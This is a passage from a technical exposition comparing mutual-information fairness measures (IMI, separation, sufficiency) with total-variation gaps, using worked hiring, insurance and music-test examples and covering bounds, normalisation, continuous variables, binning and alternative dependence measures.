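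The prediction of the model trained with zero-one loss shows which degree the applicant has, and someone who knows the degree can guess the applicant's sex correctly 80 per cent of the time. The remaining uncertainty about sex is 0.722 bits, so IND is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. Sex affects the result only through the degree, so SUF is zero. SEP therefore equals IMI, and both are about 0.278 bits.

The scores of the model trained with squared error, 0.51 and 0.49, also contain information only about the degree. They are a relabelling of the zero-one model's outputs, so all the information quantities are the same, and IMI is again 0.278 bits. But ITV is 0.588 for the zero-one model and zero for the squared-error model.

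The two measures capture different properties of the squared-error model. If the firm pays each applicant a bonus in proportion to the score, men and women receive almost the same on average, and ITV describes the outcome well. If a manager later rejects everyone who scores below 0.5, the gap between men and women rises to 60 points. IMI reflects that possibility because it depends on how much the scores reveal about an applicant's gender, not on how far apart the scores are.

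### Which results need mutual information

The basic results about separation and sufficiency hold for any measure of dependence that obeys the data-processing inequality, not just mutual information. Under separation, Ŷ depends on A only through Y, so the prediction cannot depend on A more than the label does. Under sufficiency, Y depends on A only through Ŷ, so the prediction must depend on A at least as much as the label does.

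Total variation distance is one such measure. Yeom and Tschantz point out that swapping the label and the prediction in their proof of the separation result gives the reverse inequality under sufficiency.

Total variation distance can also handle approximate separation. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two groups' predictions exceeds the distance between their labels by at most an average of the distances between their predictions within each label. Swapping labels and predictions in this argument gives a lower bound on the difference between the first two distances, and a version of the graded impossibility result follows. Total variation distance is therefore enough for readers who need only inequalities, and it reduces to the ordinary gap in the binary case.

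The exact identity does not hold for total variation distance, which has no chain rule. In the equal-rates model, the distance is 0.2 for the labels and zero for the predictions, a change of −0.2. Among applicants with the same result, the predictions for men and women differ by 0.167, and among those with the same prediction, the results differ by 0.2. Subtracting the second number from the first gives −0.033, not −0.2. With mutual information, the corresponding subtraction gives the change exactly.

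Some distances do not even give the inequalities. For numerical outcomes, Yeom and Tschantz use the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance one group's values would have to move to match the other's. Doubling every score doubles this distance without changing the information the scores contain, so a model could satisfy separation and still increase the distance.

### Comparing bits with gaps

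For two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no outcome with rates near one half, mutual information is approximately

I ≈ 0.72 × gap²

The constant is 1/(2 ln 2). The formula gives 0.0289 bits for the 20-point gap in the hiring table, and the exact value is 0.0290. It is still fairly accurate for a 40-point gap, giving 0.115 bits when the exact value is 0.119.

Because of the square, a given increase in the gap adds more bits when the gap is already large. Suppose one model widens a gap from 0 to 10 points and another from 40 to 45 points. The first model's ITV is twice as large, but its IMI is less than a quarter of the second model's. A regulator ranking the two would have to decide whether creating a moderate gap is worse than slightly widening a large one, because neither measure determines the answer.

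The two measures can even have opposite signs. Mutual information also depends on how common the outcome is. If π is one group's share of the population and p is the overall rate of positive outcomes, the approximation for small gaps becomes

I ≈ 0.72 × gap² × π(1 − π) / (p(1 − p))

A gap of 10 points therefore means more bits when positive outcomes are rare. Suppose that 15 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women pass a difficult test, and that a lenient screening model predicts a pass for 57 per cent of men and 43 per cent of women. The gap grows from 10 points to 14, but the information about sex falls from 0.021 bits to 0.014, because men are three times as likely as women to pass the test but only about a third more likely to be predicted to pass.

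| Labels (men, women) | Predictions (men, women) | ITV | IMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 55%, 45% | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 70%, 30% | 72.5%, 27.5% | 0.05 | 0.033 |
| 15%, 5% | 57%, 43% | 0.04 | −0.007 |

IMI and ITV have the same sign in one common case, where there are two groups and two outcomes, the model predicts a pass as often overall as people actually pass, and the same group has the higher pass rate in both the predictions and the actual outcomes. This is because, with the overall pass rate held constant, mutual information rises as the gap between the groups' pass rates widens in either direction.

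The results for ITV are therefore not special cases of those for IMI. A negative IMI does not guarantee that the gap has shrunk, even for yes-or-no outcomes.

### What a number of bits guarantees about the gap

An upper limit on mutual information does still limit the gap. The argument starts by writing mutual information as an average over groups:

I(Ŷ;A) = Σ P(a) D(P(Ŷ|a) ‖ P(Ŷ))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far a group's distribution of predictions is from the whole population's. By Pinsker's inequality, D is at least 2/ln 2 (about 2.89) times the square of the total variation distance between the two distributions.

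Let d be the total variation distance between two groups whose shares are π and 1 − π. The population is a mixture of the groups, so the group with share π lies at a distance of (1 − π)d from it, and the other group lies at a distance of πd. Putting these distances into Pinsker's inequality and averaging gives

I(Ŷ;A) ≥ 2.89 × π(1 − π) × d²

For equal groups this is 0.72 × d², so the approximation in the previous section is also a lower bound. For predictions between 0 and 1, the gap between group means is at most d, so the bound also holds with |ATV(Ŷ)| in place of d.

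There is also an upper bound, I(Ŷ;A) ≤ H(A) × d. When the distance is d, the two groups' predictions overlap by 1 − d. One could reproduce them by drawing predictions for a random share 1 − d of people from a distribution common to both groups, and drawing the rest from distributions that depend on the group. Predictions from the common distribution carry no information about A, and the others carry at most H(A) each.

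(The appendix to *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* uses a bound of the Pinsker type for equal groups, but prints a constant four times too large. For two distributions that do not overlap, it would require 2 nats of information about a variable with an entropy of only 0.69.)

With these bounds, a developer can use SEP to calculate how much a model could have widened the gap. Suppose the developer of a model for the 100 applicants knows that SEP is at most 0.005 bits. The legacy is 0.029 bits, so IND is at most 0.034 bits, and the gap in the predictions is at most √(0.034/0.72), or about 22 points. The gap in the labels was 20 points, so the model widened it by at most about 2 points. IMI alone would not be enough for this calculation, because the same number of extra bits allows a much larger increase in the gap when the legacy is small.

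The bounds also cover decisions that other people make later. In the squared-error version of the hiring test, the scores have an IND of 0.278 bits. Any accept-or-reject rule that uses only those scores therefore produces a gap of at most 62 points. The cut-off at 0.5 produces a gap of 60 points.

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, proved a general version of this guarantee. In their setting, a developer transforms people's data before passing it to others, who may build any classifier from it. Earlier researchers had used the data-processing inequality to justify limiting the mutual information between the transformed data and the protected attribute. Gupta and colleagues object that this inequality only limits the information in the final decision, and by itself implies nothing about the difference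 in acceptance rates. They prove that the mutual information is at least some increasing function of that difference that also depends on the groups' shares. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) adds that the function is convex, so each further point of difference raises this minimum by at least as many bits as the one before.

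### Small groups

Mutual information about an attribute A cannot exceed the attribute's entropy, H(A). With two groups of equal size, the limit is 1 bit. If a minority makes up 1 per cent of the population, the limit is only 0.081 bits, because anyone who guesses that a person belongs to the majority is already right 99 per cent of the time. Even a model that accepted the whole majority and rejected the whole minority would have an IND of 0.081 bits.

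IND shrinks by an even larger proportion when the gap between groups is less extreme. A model that predicts a pass for 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other has an IND of 0.278 bits when the groups are equal in size. If the lower-rate group makes up only 1 per cent of the population, IND falls to 0.012 bits, although each member of that group faces the same disadvantage as before.

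The same IND guarantees less when one group is small. An IND of 0.01 bits limits the gap to 12 points when the groups are equal in size, but to 59 points when the minority makes up 1 per cent. A tolerance that sounds strict may therefore give a small minority almost no protection.

With three or more groups, a reduction in dependence between the large groups can hide harm to a small one. Suppose two large groups have pass rates of 60 and 40 per cent, and a third group, with 1 per cent of the population, has a pass rate of 50 per cent. A model predicts a pass for half of each large group and for nobody in the small one. LEG is 0.029 bits and IND is 0.010, so IMI is −0.019. The model reduces dependence overall, but it rejects everyone in the small group, including the half who would have passed.

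One remedy is to report the divergence D for each group separately, without multiplying it by the group's share. Another is to weight people so that every group counts equally. The identity still holds for the weighted population. Weighting also does not affect whether separation or sufficiency holds exactly, because it changes how much each group counts but not how labels and predictions are related within it. For two groups with rates of 80 and 20 per cent, weighting restores the value of 0.278 bits, whatever the minority's real size.

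### Normalisation

The usual way of scaling the gaps to run from 0 to 1 breaks the identity. Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, divide each gap by a different entropy:

- IND / H(A)
- SEP / H(A|Y)
- SUF / H(A|Ŷ)

A normalised IND of 1 means that the predictions completely reveal the attribute. A value of 1 for either of the other ratios means that the label and prediction together reveal it. Hertweck and Räz use the same ratios to evaluate their models but not to train them, and note that H(A|Ŷ) must be recalculated for every model.

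Subtracting the normalised SUF from the normalised SEP does not give a normalised IMI. A little algebra shows that the result is

IMI × H(A|Y,Ŷ) / ( H(A|Y) × H(A|Ŷ) )

This difference has the same sign as IMI unless label and prediction together reveal the attribute, in which case it is zero whatever the IMI. Its size can be misleading. If the labels already carry half the possible information about the attribute and the model satisfies sufficiency, the difference is twice IMI/H(A). For the equal-reliability model, it is only slightly larger, at 0.098 instead of 0.0955.

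To compare different notions of fairness on a common range, Monnier and colleagues also suggest dividing by the entropy of the outcome instead of the attribute. Applied to labels and predictions, this can reverse the sign of the comparison. Suppose that 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women pass, while a model predicts a pass for only 15 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women. LEG is 0.029 bits and IND is 0.021 bits, so IMI is negative. But the predictions have an entropy of only 0.469 bits, because most of them are fails, whereas the labels have an entropy of 1 bit. After division, the value is 0.045 for the predictions and still 0.029 for the labels, so the model appears to add dependence.

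Dividing every term by H(A) avoids both problems. LEG, IND, SEP and SUF all measure information about A, so dividing them all by H(A) preserves the identity, the bounds and the signs. IMI/H(A) is the share of the uncertainty about A that the predictions remove, minus the share that the labels remove. Dividing by H(A) does not fully correct for group size, however. With rates of 80 and 20 per cent, IND/H(A) is 0.278 for equal groups but 0.147 when the lower-rate group is 1 per cent of the population.

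## Continuous labels, predictions and attributes

A car insurer may want to know whether its model's predicted costs depend on drivers' ages more strongly than the actual costs do. ITV compares two groups, but age doesn't divide naturally into two. Ashurst and colleagues use mutual information partly because it can also measure the dependence between two numerical quantities. The subtraction stays the same, but each term needs a new definition, under which it can be infinite.

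### Densities and mixtures

A continuous variable takes any exact value with probability zero, so a sum over combinations of values no longer works. If X and Z have a joint density, an integral replaces the sum:

I(X;Z) = ∫∫ p(x,z) log₂ ( p(x,z) / (p(x) p(z)) ) dx dz

Steinberg and colleagues compute the mutual information between a continuous variable, such as a score, and a categorical one, such as sex, by integrating over the first and summing over the second. Suppose there are as many women as men, women's scores are uniform between 0.25 and 0.75, and men's are uniform between 0 and 1. The means are equal, so ATV is zero. Three quarters of all scores lie between 0.25 and 0.75, and two thirds of those belong to women, so a score in that range leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about sex. Every score outside that range belongs to a man, so it leaves no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty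 is 0.689 bits, compared with 1 bit when the score is unknown, so the mutual information is 0.311 bits.

Some variables are partly discrete and partly continuous. Most drivers cost their insurer exactly nothing in a given year, while the rest cost amounts that vary continuously. A more general definition covers these too. It is the divergence between the actual joint distribution and the one that X and Z would have if they were independent:

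I(X;Z) = D( P_XZ ‖ P_X × P_Z )

The divergence is the average logarithm of a ratio, called the Radon–Nikodym derivative, that compares how likely each pair (x,z) is under the two distributions. It is a ratio of probabilities at values with positive probability and a ratio of densities elsewhere. *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (2017) builds an estimator on this form. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) uses an equivalent definition, the supremum (least upper bound) of the ordinary mutual information between the binned variables over all ways of sorting each variable into finitely many bins.

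### Why continuous entropy is different

For discrete variables, mutual information is a difference between two entropies. The continuous counterpart of entropy is differential entropy:

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx

Differential entropy can be negative, and it depends on the unit of measurement. For a normal variable with standard deviation σ, it is ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits. If ages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 years, this gives 5.37 bits when age is measured in years, 8.95 bits in months and −1.27 bits in centuries, although the uncertainty about anyone's age is the same in all three.

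The ordinary entropy of a continuous variable also does not converge to its differential entropy as bins become finer. It grows without limit, by about one bit each time the bin width halves. Mutual information avoids both problems. When the differential entropies are finite, I(X;Z) = h(X) − h(X|Z), and a change of unit adds the same constant to both terms.

However, a continuous attribute has no finite H(A), so H(A) cannot set an upper limit on IND and LEG or be used to scale them from 0 to 1. Dividing by the differential entropy h(A) instead would give different results for ages in years and ages in months, and a negative result for ages in centuries. A term still has an upper limit if either of its variables is discrete with finite entropy. For example, a yes-or-no prediction carries at most 1 bit about age, and a continuous score carries at most H(A) about sex.

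### The identity needs finite terms

Ashurst and colleagues prove IMI = SEP − SUF for discrete variables and note that the same steps work for continuous ones because the chain rule still holds. The equation LEG + SEP = IND + SUF holds even when some terms are infinite, but subtracting terms from both sides is valid only if those terms are finite, a condition they omit. All four terms are finite when I(A;Y,Ŷ), the information that the label and prediction jointly carry about the attribute, is finite.

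### The normal case

If two variables are jointly normal with correlation ρ, their mutual information is

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

To see why, suppose X has variance σ². Once Z is known, X is still normal, but its variance falls to (1 − ρ²)σ². Subtracting the two differential entropies cancels everything except the ratio of the variances. If A is jointly normal with Y and with Ŷ, it follows that

IMI = ½ log₂ ( (1 − ρ_Y²) / (1 − ρ_Ŷ²) )

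where ρ_Y and ρ_Ŷ are the correlations of label and prediction with the attribute. Suppose the label has a correlation of 0.3 with age and the prediction has a correlation of 0.5. Then

- LEG = −½ log₂(0.91) = 0.068 bits
- IND = −½ log₂(0.75) = 0.208 bits

and IMI is 0.1395 bits, or about 0.140.

These bits can be converted into years. If ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, knowing the label reduces it to 9.5 years and knowing the prediction reduces it to 8.7. The standard deviation given the prediction is 2 to the power −IMI, or 0.91, times that given the label, so the prediction places a person's age within a range about 9 per cent narrower than the label does.

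SEP and SUF also depend on how closely the prediction follows the label. The joint information is −½ log₂(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance in age that label and prediction explain together. Subtracting LEG from it gives SEP, and subtracting IND gives SUF:

| Correlation between Y and Ŷ | SEP | SUF | IMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1637 | 0.0242 | 0.1395 |
| 0.6 | 0.1395 | 0 | 0.1395 |
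| 0.8 | 0.1667 | 0.0272 | 0.1395 |
| 0.97 | 1.2064 | 1.0669 | 0.1395 |

In the last row the prediction is nearly a copy of the label, yet SEP and SUF are both above 1 bit because the small difference between the two contains a lot of information about age. The largest possible correlation between label and prediction is about 0.976. It occurs when both are exact weighted sums of age and one other quantity, such as annual mileage, with different weights. Anyone who knows both sums can solve for the age, so SEP and SUF are infinite and SEP − SUF is undefined. IND and LEG have not changed, and IMI is still 0.1395 bits.

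### Infinite and undefined values

IMI itself has no finite value when a continuous prediction is an exact, non-constant function of a continuous attribute. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* (2016) shows that a variable that is not discrete carries infinite information about itself. An insurer's price also carries infinite information about age if it is £500 plus a penny for each year of age, without rounding. Suppose the customers are sorted by price into m bands of equal size. Age determines the price and therefore the band, so price and age share at least log₂ m bits, or about 10 bits for a thousand bands. Because m has no upper limit, the shared information is infinite.

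The information is infinite even though a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old pay almost the same. It would also be infinite if the price rose by £100 with each year of age. If the insurer took the price that rises by a penny a year and rounded it to the nearest pound, customers under 50 would pay £500 and the rest £501, so the price would carry at most 1 bit of information about age.

Mutual information can be infinite even if the exact relationship applies to only some people. Suppose the insurer prices 1 per cent of drivers by age alone because they have no driving record, and gives everyone else a random price from a continuous range. The probability that a driver's age and price fit the age formula exactly is then 1 per cent, but it would be zero if age and price were independent. The mutual information is therefore infinite.

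IMI is +∞ if only IND is infinite and −∞ if only LEG is. If both are infinite, IMI is undefined. This last case occurs even for a perfect predictor of a label that age determines, although such a predictor adds no dependence on age.

Grouping the attribute makes every term finite. If customers have 64 equally common ages in whole years, no term can exceed 6 bits. When the label reveals the exact age and the prediction copies the label, LEG and IND are both 6 bits and IMI is zero, as it should be. If the prediction instead depends only on how far a customer's age is from the middle of the range, each prediction fits two ages, so IND is 5 bits and IMI is −1 bit. Finer groups raise LEG and IND equally, so IMI stays at −1 bit. SEP − SUF gives the same answer without any grouping, because SEP is 0 when the label reveals the exact age, and SUF is 1 bit when the label shows which of the two ages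 is correct.

Grouping helps less when only one term is infinite. For the insurer with the penny price list, IND is 6 bits when age is grouped in years but about 14.5 bits when it is grouped in days, while a finite LEG barely changes. The size of IMI then depends mostly on how precisely the insurer records age.

### Rescaling the prediction

Any one-to-one rescaling of the prediction leaves IMI unchanged. If u = g(ŷ), where g is smooth and one-to-one, the change of variable divides both p(ŷ,a) and p(ŷ) by |g′(ŷ)|, which cancels in the ratio inside the logarithm. For rescalings that are not smooth, the data-processing inequality gives the same result, since each version of the prediction can be computed from the other. SEP and SUF do not change either, and the label can be rescaled differently from the prediction.

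This matters when labels and predictions use different scales, for example when a model predicts the logarithm of pay. Suppose log pay has a standard deviation of 1 and is jointly normal with age, with a correlation of 0.5. The correlation between age and pay in pounds is then only 0.38. A model that predicted the logarithm of each person's pay perfectly would have an IMI of zero, but putting the correlations 0.5 and 0.38 into the normal formula would give 0.094 bits. The formula is wrong here because pay in pounds is not jointly normal with age. When age is normal, the formula gives a lower bound on each term whatever the distribution of the other variable, but the difference between two lower bounds can be above or below the true IMI.

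Because mutual information is invariant to rescaling, a model that multiplied every age difference in pay by ten would have the same IMI as one that did not. *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* (2023) criticises another measure, maximal correlation, because it cannot register effects of scale, and the same objection applies to mutual information. If the size of the differences matters, as it does for pay and prices, a developer needs a second measure in pounds.

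### Binning

Analysts often sort continuous values into bins before calculating mutual information. Binning the label or the prediction can lower LEG or IND but never raise it, because the bin is a function of the original value. But IMI is a difference, so binning can move it in either direction and change its sign.

Suppose labels and predictions both lie between 0 and 1, and there are as many men as women. The label is above 0.5 for 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, and is uniform within each half. The prediction is in the middle half, between 0.25 and 0.75, for 80 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men, and is uniform within the middle and within the outer part. Three ways of binning both variables give these values in bits:

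| Bins | LEG | IND | IMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four quarters | 0.029 | 0.278 | 0.249 |
| Below and above 0.5 | 0.029 | 0 | −0.029 |
| Middle half and outer part | 0 | 0.278 | 0.278 |

Binning into quarters gives the true values because the densities are constant within each quarter. Cutting at 0.5 hides all the dependence in the predictions but none in the labels, so a model that adds a lot of dependence appears to remove some. Using the same bins for labels and predictions therefore does not prevent this error.

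Using different bins for labels and predictions can be worse. If the labels had the same distribution as these predictions and the model copied the labels exactly, the true IMI would be zero. Sorting the labels into halves and the predictions into quarters would give an IMI of 0.278 bits. SEP would also rise from zero to 0.278 bits, because the quarters keep detail that the halves lose. The identity holds in all these cases, so checking it will not expose a bad choice of bins. As the bins for both variables become finer, LEG and IND approach their true values, and if those are finite, so does IMI. With real data, finer bins also contain fewer people, which creates a separate estimation problem.

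### Other measures of dependence

Most research on fairness with continuous attributes uses measures other than mutual information. The simplest is ordinary correlation, which can miss dependence altogether. *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019) gives the example of a variable uniform between −1 and 1, which has zero correlation with its own square. Age and price could likewise have zero correlation if an insurer charges the youngest and oldest drivers most.

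Maximal correlation, also called the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi coefficient, corrects this by taking the largest correlation between any function of one variable and any function of the other. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) uses it for both discrete and continuous data. It is zero only when the variables are independent, and one-to-one rescaling doesn't change it. For jointly normal variables it equals |ρ|, as *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) notes, so in the age example it rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Under separation it cannot rise from label to prediction, because any function of the prediction then correlates with the attribute only through that function's average for each label, which is itself a function of the label.

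Maximal correlation never exceeds 1, so its growth from label to prediction is always defined. But it equals 1 whenever the prediction is an exact, non-constant function of age. A rule that rejects everyone over 60 therefore gets the same value as a price that reveals each customer's exact birthday, even though the rule gives at most 1 bit of information about age.

Maximal correlation also lacks a chain rule, so it has no counterpart of IMI = SEP − SUF. *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues, 2013) reviews a theorem by Witsenhausen that when two independent pairs of variables are combined, the maximal correlation of the combination is the larger of the pairs' two values. The mutual information of the combination is the sum of the pairs' mutual information. Suppose an insurer's car premium has a correlation of 0.5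 with age and its home premium has a correlation of 0.4 with income, and the two pairs are jointly normal and independent of each other. For both premiums and both attributes together, the maximal correlation is 0.5, the same as for car premiums and age alone, while mutual information rises from 0.208 to 0.333 bits. Maximal correlation would not reflect any added dependence weaker than the strongest one already present.

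Combining the two measures can also produce a false bound. Under separation, IND cannot exceed LEG, and a result claimed by Erkip and Cover would imply that it cannot exceed LEG times the squared maximal correlation between label and prediction. Anantharam and colleagues disprove the claimed result with a counterexample. In the terms used here, it has a LEG of 0.0913 bits and a squared maximal correlation of 0.6. This would limit IND to 0.0548 bits, but IND is 0.0558 bits. The correct multiplier in this example is 0.632.

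Kernel measures simplify calculation by limiting the search to functions generated by a chosen kernel, a formula for how similar two values are. With a rich enough kernel, they are still zero only under independence, but their size depends on the kernel and usually on the scale of the data. Processing can turn a pattern that barely affects the measure into one that affects it strongly, so the measure can rise even under separation. Converting values to ranks first removes the effect of increasing rescalings, but the measure can still rise in this way.

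*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) proposes using integral probability metrics, which compare two distributions by the largest difference in the mean of any function from a chosen family. Comparing the predictions for each age with those for everyone, then averaging the differences over all ages, gives a single number. If the family contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the metric is the total variation distance, which cannot rise under separation, but metrics based on narrower families may not have this guarantee.

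*Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) also lists pairwise fairness, which compares pairs of people. One version measures how often the older of two people gets the higher prediction. In the jointly normal example, the older person has the higher label 60 per cent of the time and the higher prediction 67 per cent of the time. These figures are easier to explain than bits, but a U-shaped relationship with age could leave them at 50 per cent.

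| Measure | Zero only under independence | Unchanged by one-to-one rescaling | Cannot rise under separation | Exact identity | Always finite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if terms are finite | No |
| Ordinary correlation (absolute value) | No | No | No | No | Yes, if variances are finite |
| Maximal correlation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kernel measures | With a rich kernel | Usually not | No | No | With a bounded kernel |
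| Average total variation distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pairwise comparison | No | Only if order is kept | No | No | Yes |

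## Why accurate scores can reveal more about the attribute than labels do

ITV and IMI apply to any predictor, but most models are trained to minimize an average loss. The choice of loss and inputs then largely determines both measures, which can differ widely. For example, the most accurate score available may have an ITV of exactly zero and the largest possible IMI.

### When the best predictor widens the gap

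Ashurst and colleagues study when training creates an incentive for a positive ITV, meaning that every predictor with the lowest possible expected loss has a positive ITV. They represent a prediction problem as a graph whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Many sets of probabilities fit the same graph, so the graph alone can show only whether an incentive is possible.

If the loss can be anything, an incentive is possible exactly when some input

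- can be statistically related to the attribute, and
- can improve predictions of the label when the model already has the other inputs.

Without such an input, a model can predict as well as possible while ignoring everything related to the attribute. Its average prediction is then the same in every group, so ITV cannot be positive. The degree in the hiring test is such an input, and the model trained there with zero-one loss had an ITV of 0.588.

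Under squared error or cross-entropy (the logarithmic loss commonly used to train classifiers), the best prediction is the expected label given the inputs. For losses with this property, an incentive also requires that the attribute is not an input and that adding it could improve the predictions. In the hiring test, adding sex could not improve them, because sex affects the result only through the degree. The squared-error model in that test had an ITV of zero.

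Giving the model the attribute therefore removes the incentive under these losses. If X stands for the other inputs, the best prediction is now E(Y|X,A). Its average over the people in group a is

E(Ŷ|a) = E( E(Y|X,a) | a ) = E(Y|a)

so each group's mean prediction equals its mean label, and ITV is zero.

To find out how often the incentive arises, Ashurst and colleagues generated random six-variable models that met the graphical conditions, 1,000 for each type of loss. ITV exceeded 0.01 in 20 per cent of the models with zero-one loss and in 16 per cent of those with a loss minimised by predicting the expected label. Changing the number of variables or the density of arrows made little difference. These percentages are weak evidence of how often deployed models widen gaps, because real problems differ from random ones, partly because developers choose inputs that predict the label. But the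 results do show that the effect does not depend on carefully chosen numbers.

### A biased test at the start of a music course

*A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (Chiappa and Isaac, 2019) describes a music course with an ability test at the start and another at the end. Results in both tests depend on musical aptitude, but the examiners in the first test discriminate against women. A model predicts the result of the final test from the result of the first. Sex and the final result are independent, but the predictions depend on sex because they carry over the bias in the first test.

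Ashurst and colleagues give a numerical example of a pass-or-fail version. There are as many women as men, and half of each group has high aptitude. In the final test, 95 per cent of people with high aptitude pass, as do 5 per cent of those with low aptitude. In the first test, all the men with high aptitude pass, but only 90 per cent of the women with high aptitude do. Among people with low aptitude, 5 per cent of each sex pass the first test.

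Half of each group passes the final test, so ATV(Y) and LEG are both zero. The best scores under squared error or cross-entropy are:

| First test | Sex | Score if sex is not an input | Score if sex is an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Men | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Failed | Women | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Passed | Men | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Passed | Women | 0.905 | 0.903 |

Of every 1,000 women, for example, 525 fail the first test, and 50 of those have high aptitude, which is about 9.5 per cent. A woman who fails it therefore passes the final test with probability 0.095 × 0.95 + 0.905 × 0.05 = 0.136. Every man who fails it has low aptitude, so his probability is 0.05. (Ashurst and colleagues print 0.01 for these men. That would make the men's average score 0.481 and the women's 0.5, so ITV would be 0.019 and not the zero that they report.)

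Without sex as an input, the average score is 0.520 for men and 0.480 for women, because 52.5 per cent of men and 47.5 per cent of women pass the first test. ITV is therefore 0.04. With sex as an input, the model can treat a fail as weaker evidence of low aptitude in a woman than in a man, so both averages are 0.5 and ITV is zero.

Women who fail the first test gain about 0.04 from the correction, while those who pass it lose about 0.002. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that women with high aptitude who passed may think this unfair.

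IMI ranks the two models the other way round. Without sex as an input, the score takes only two values, one for each first result, so IND and IMI are both 0.0018 bits. With sex as an input, the score takes four values, one for each combination of sex and first result. Anyone who knows the table can then read a person's sex from the score, so IND and IMI are both 1 bit, the maximum. Half of the people have scores of 0.907 or 0.903, a difference too small to matter for most purposes, but these count as distinct values in mutual information.

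Adding the attribute does not always have this effect. In Chiappa and Isaac's own version, test results are continuous, with the first equal to αA + βM and the final one equal to γM, where M is aptitude. A least-squares model with A as an input gives it a coefficient of −αγ/β, which cancels the bias and leaves Ŷ = γM. The prediction contains no information about sex, so both ITV and IMI are zero. Subtraction works in this version because the bias shifts every woman's result by the same amount. In the pass-or-fail version, the bias makes the first test less reliable for women, and no adjustment to the score can restore the lost information about their aptitude.

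### Calibration within groups makes IMI positive

The music example illustrates a general result for labels that are 0 or 1. A score is calibrated within each group if, among the people in any group who have a score of s, a share s have a label of 1. Once the score is known, the group then says nothing more about the label, so the score satisfies sufficiency. SUF is zero, and the identity IMI = SEP − SUF becomes

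IMI = SEP ≥ 0

Calibration within groups also makes each group's mean score equal its mean label, so ITV is exactly zero.

IMI can also be zero, but only in special cases. It requires SEP to be zero, which means the score satisfies separation. Under separation, the gap between groups in mean scores equals the gap in pass rates times (e₁ − e₀), where e₁ and e₀ are the mean scores of people with labels of 1 and 0. Calibration makes the two gaps equal, so if the pass rates differ, e₁ − e₀ must be 1, which happens only when every prediction is certain and correct. If the pass rates are the same, LEG is zero, and IMI is zero only when the scores have the same distribution in every group. All other scores that are calibrated within groups have a positive IMI.

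The result needs a binary label, because the mean of a 0/1 variable determines its whole distribution. In the earlier three-grade example, every woman gets 1 and the men are split evenly between 0 and 2, so the labels fully reveal sex. A model that predicts 1 for everyone has the right mean in each group, but its predictions reveal nothing about sex, so IMI is −1 bit.

### What ordinary training achieves

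Developers rarely train for calibration within groups, but they often get close to it anyway. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, define a score's excess risk as its loss minus the loss of the best possible score that uses both the inputs and the attribute. They measure the violation of sufficiency by how much, on average, the expected label given the score changes when one also learns the group. Under squared error, this violation is at most four times the square root of the excess risk, so a score whose squared error is within 0.0001 of the best possible can violate sufficiency by at most 0.04.

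Liu and colleagues do not use mutual information, but cross-entropy gives a simpler bound in bits. Three facts are enough:

1. The average cross-entropy of a score is at least H(Y|Ŷ), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the score is known.
2. The best score that uses X and A has a cross-entropy of H(Y|X,A). This is at most H(Y|Ŷ,A), because anyone who knows X and A can calculate Ŷ.
3. SUF is H(Y|Ŷ) − H(Y|Ŷ,A).

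SUF is therefore no larger than the excess cross-entropy, so a model whose cross-entropy is within 0.005 bits of the best possible removes at most 0.005 bits of dependence. In the music example, the score without sex has an excess cross-entropy of 0.0081 bits, which equals its SUF. Subtracting this from its SEP of 0.0099 bits gives an IMI of 0.0018 bits.

Low loss does not make SEP small. Liu and colleagues prove that the best possible score violates separation by at least C × Q, where C is the share of the variance in the labels that nobody could predict from the inputs and the attribute, and Q is the average distance between a group's pass rate and the overall rate. For the 100 job applicants, with pass rates of 60 and 40 per cent, Q is 0.1. If half of the variance in their results is unpredictable, the violation is at least 0.05. By Pinsker's inequality, SEP is therefore at least 2.89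 × 0.05², or 0.0072 bits. Since SUF is zero for the best possible score, its IMI is also at least this much, which is a quarter of the legacy.

Experimental results are consistent with the theory. Liu and colleagues trained logistic regression on the Adult census data, which covers 48,842 people. Leaving the group attribute out of the inputs made the scores only slightly less calibrated, and the groups' 95 per cent confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. With more training examples, the loss and the sufficiency violation fell, but the separation violation did not. Using fewer features increased the sufficiency violation.

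Liu and colleagues say this outcome requires a flexible enough model, enough data, and inputs that roughly predict the attribute. The music model without sex as an input does not meet the last requirement.

### Removing noise is enough

In the music example, the model had sex as an input, and small differences in its score encoded sex. IMI can be positive without either of these. A model can add information about an attribute just by leaving out the random variation in the labels.

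Suppose A is a driver's age, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The driver's underlying risk, X, equals 0.5A plus independent noise, and X has a variance of 1. The driver's actual cost is Y = X plus luck, which also has a variance of 1 and is independent of everything else. All the variables are normally distributed. A model given X but not A makes the best prediction, Ŷ = X, and adding A as an input would not improve it.

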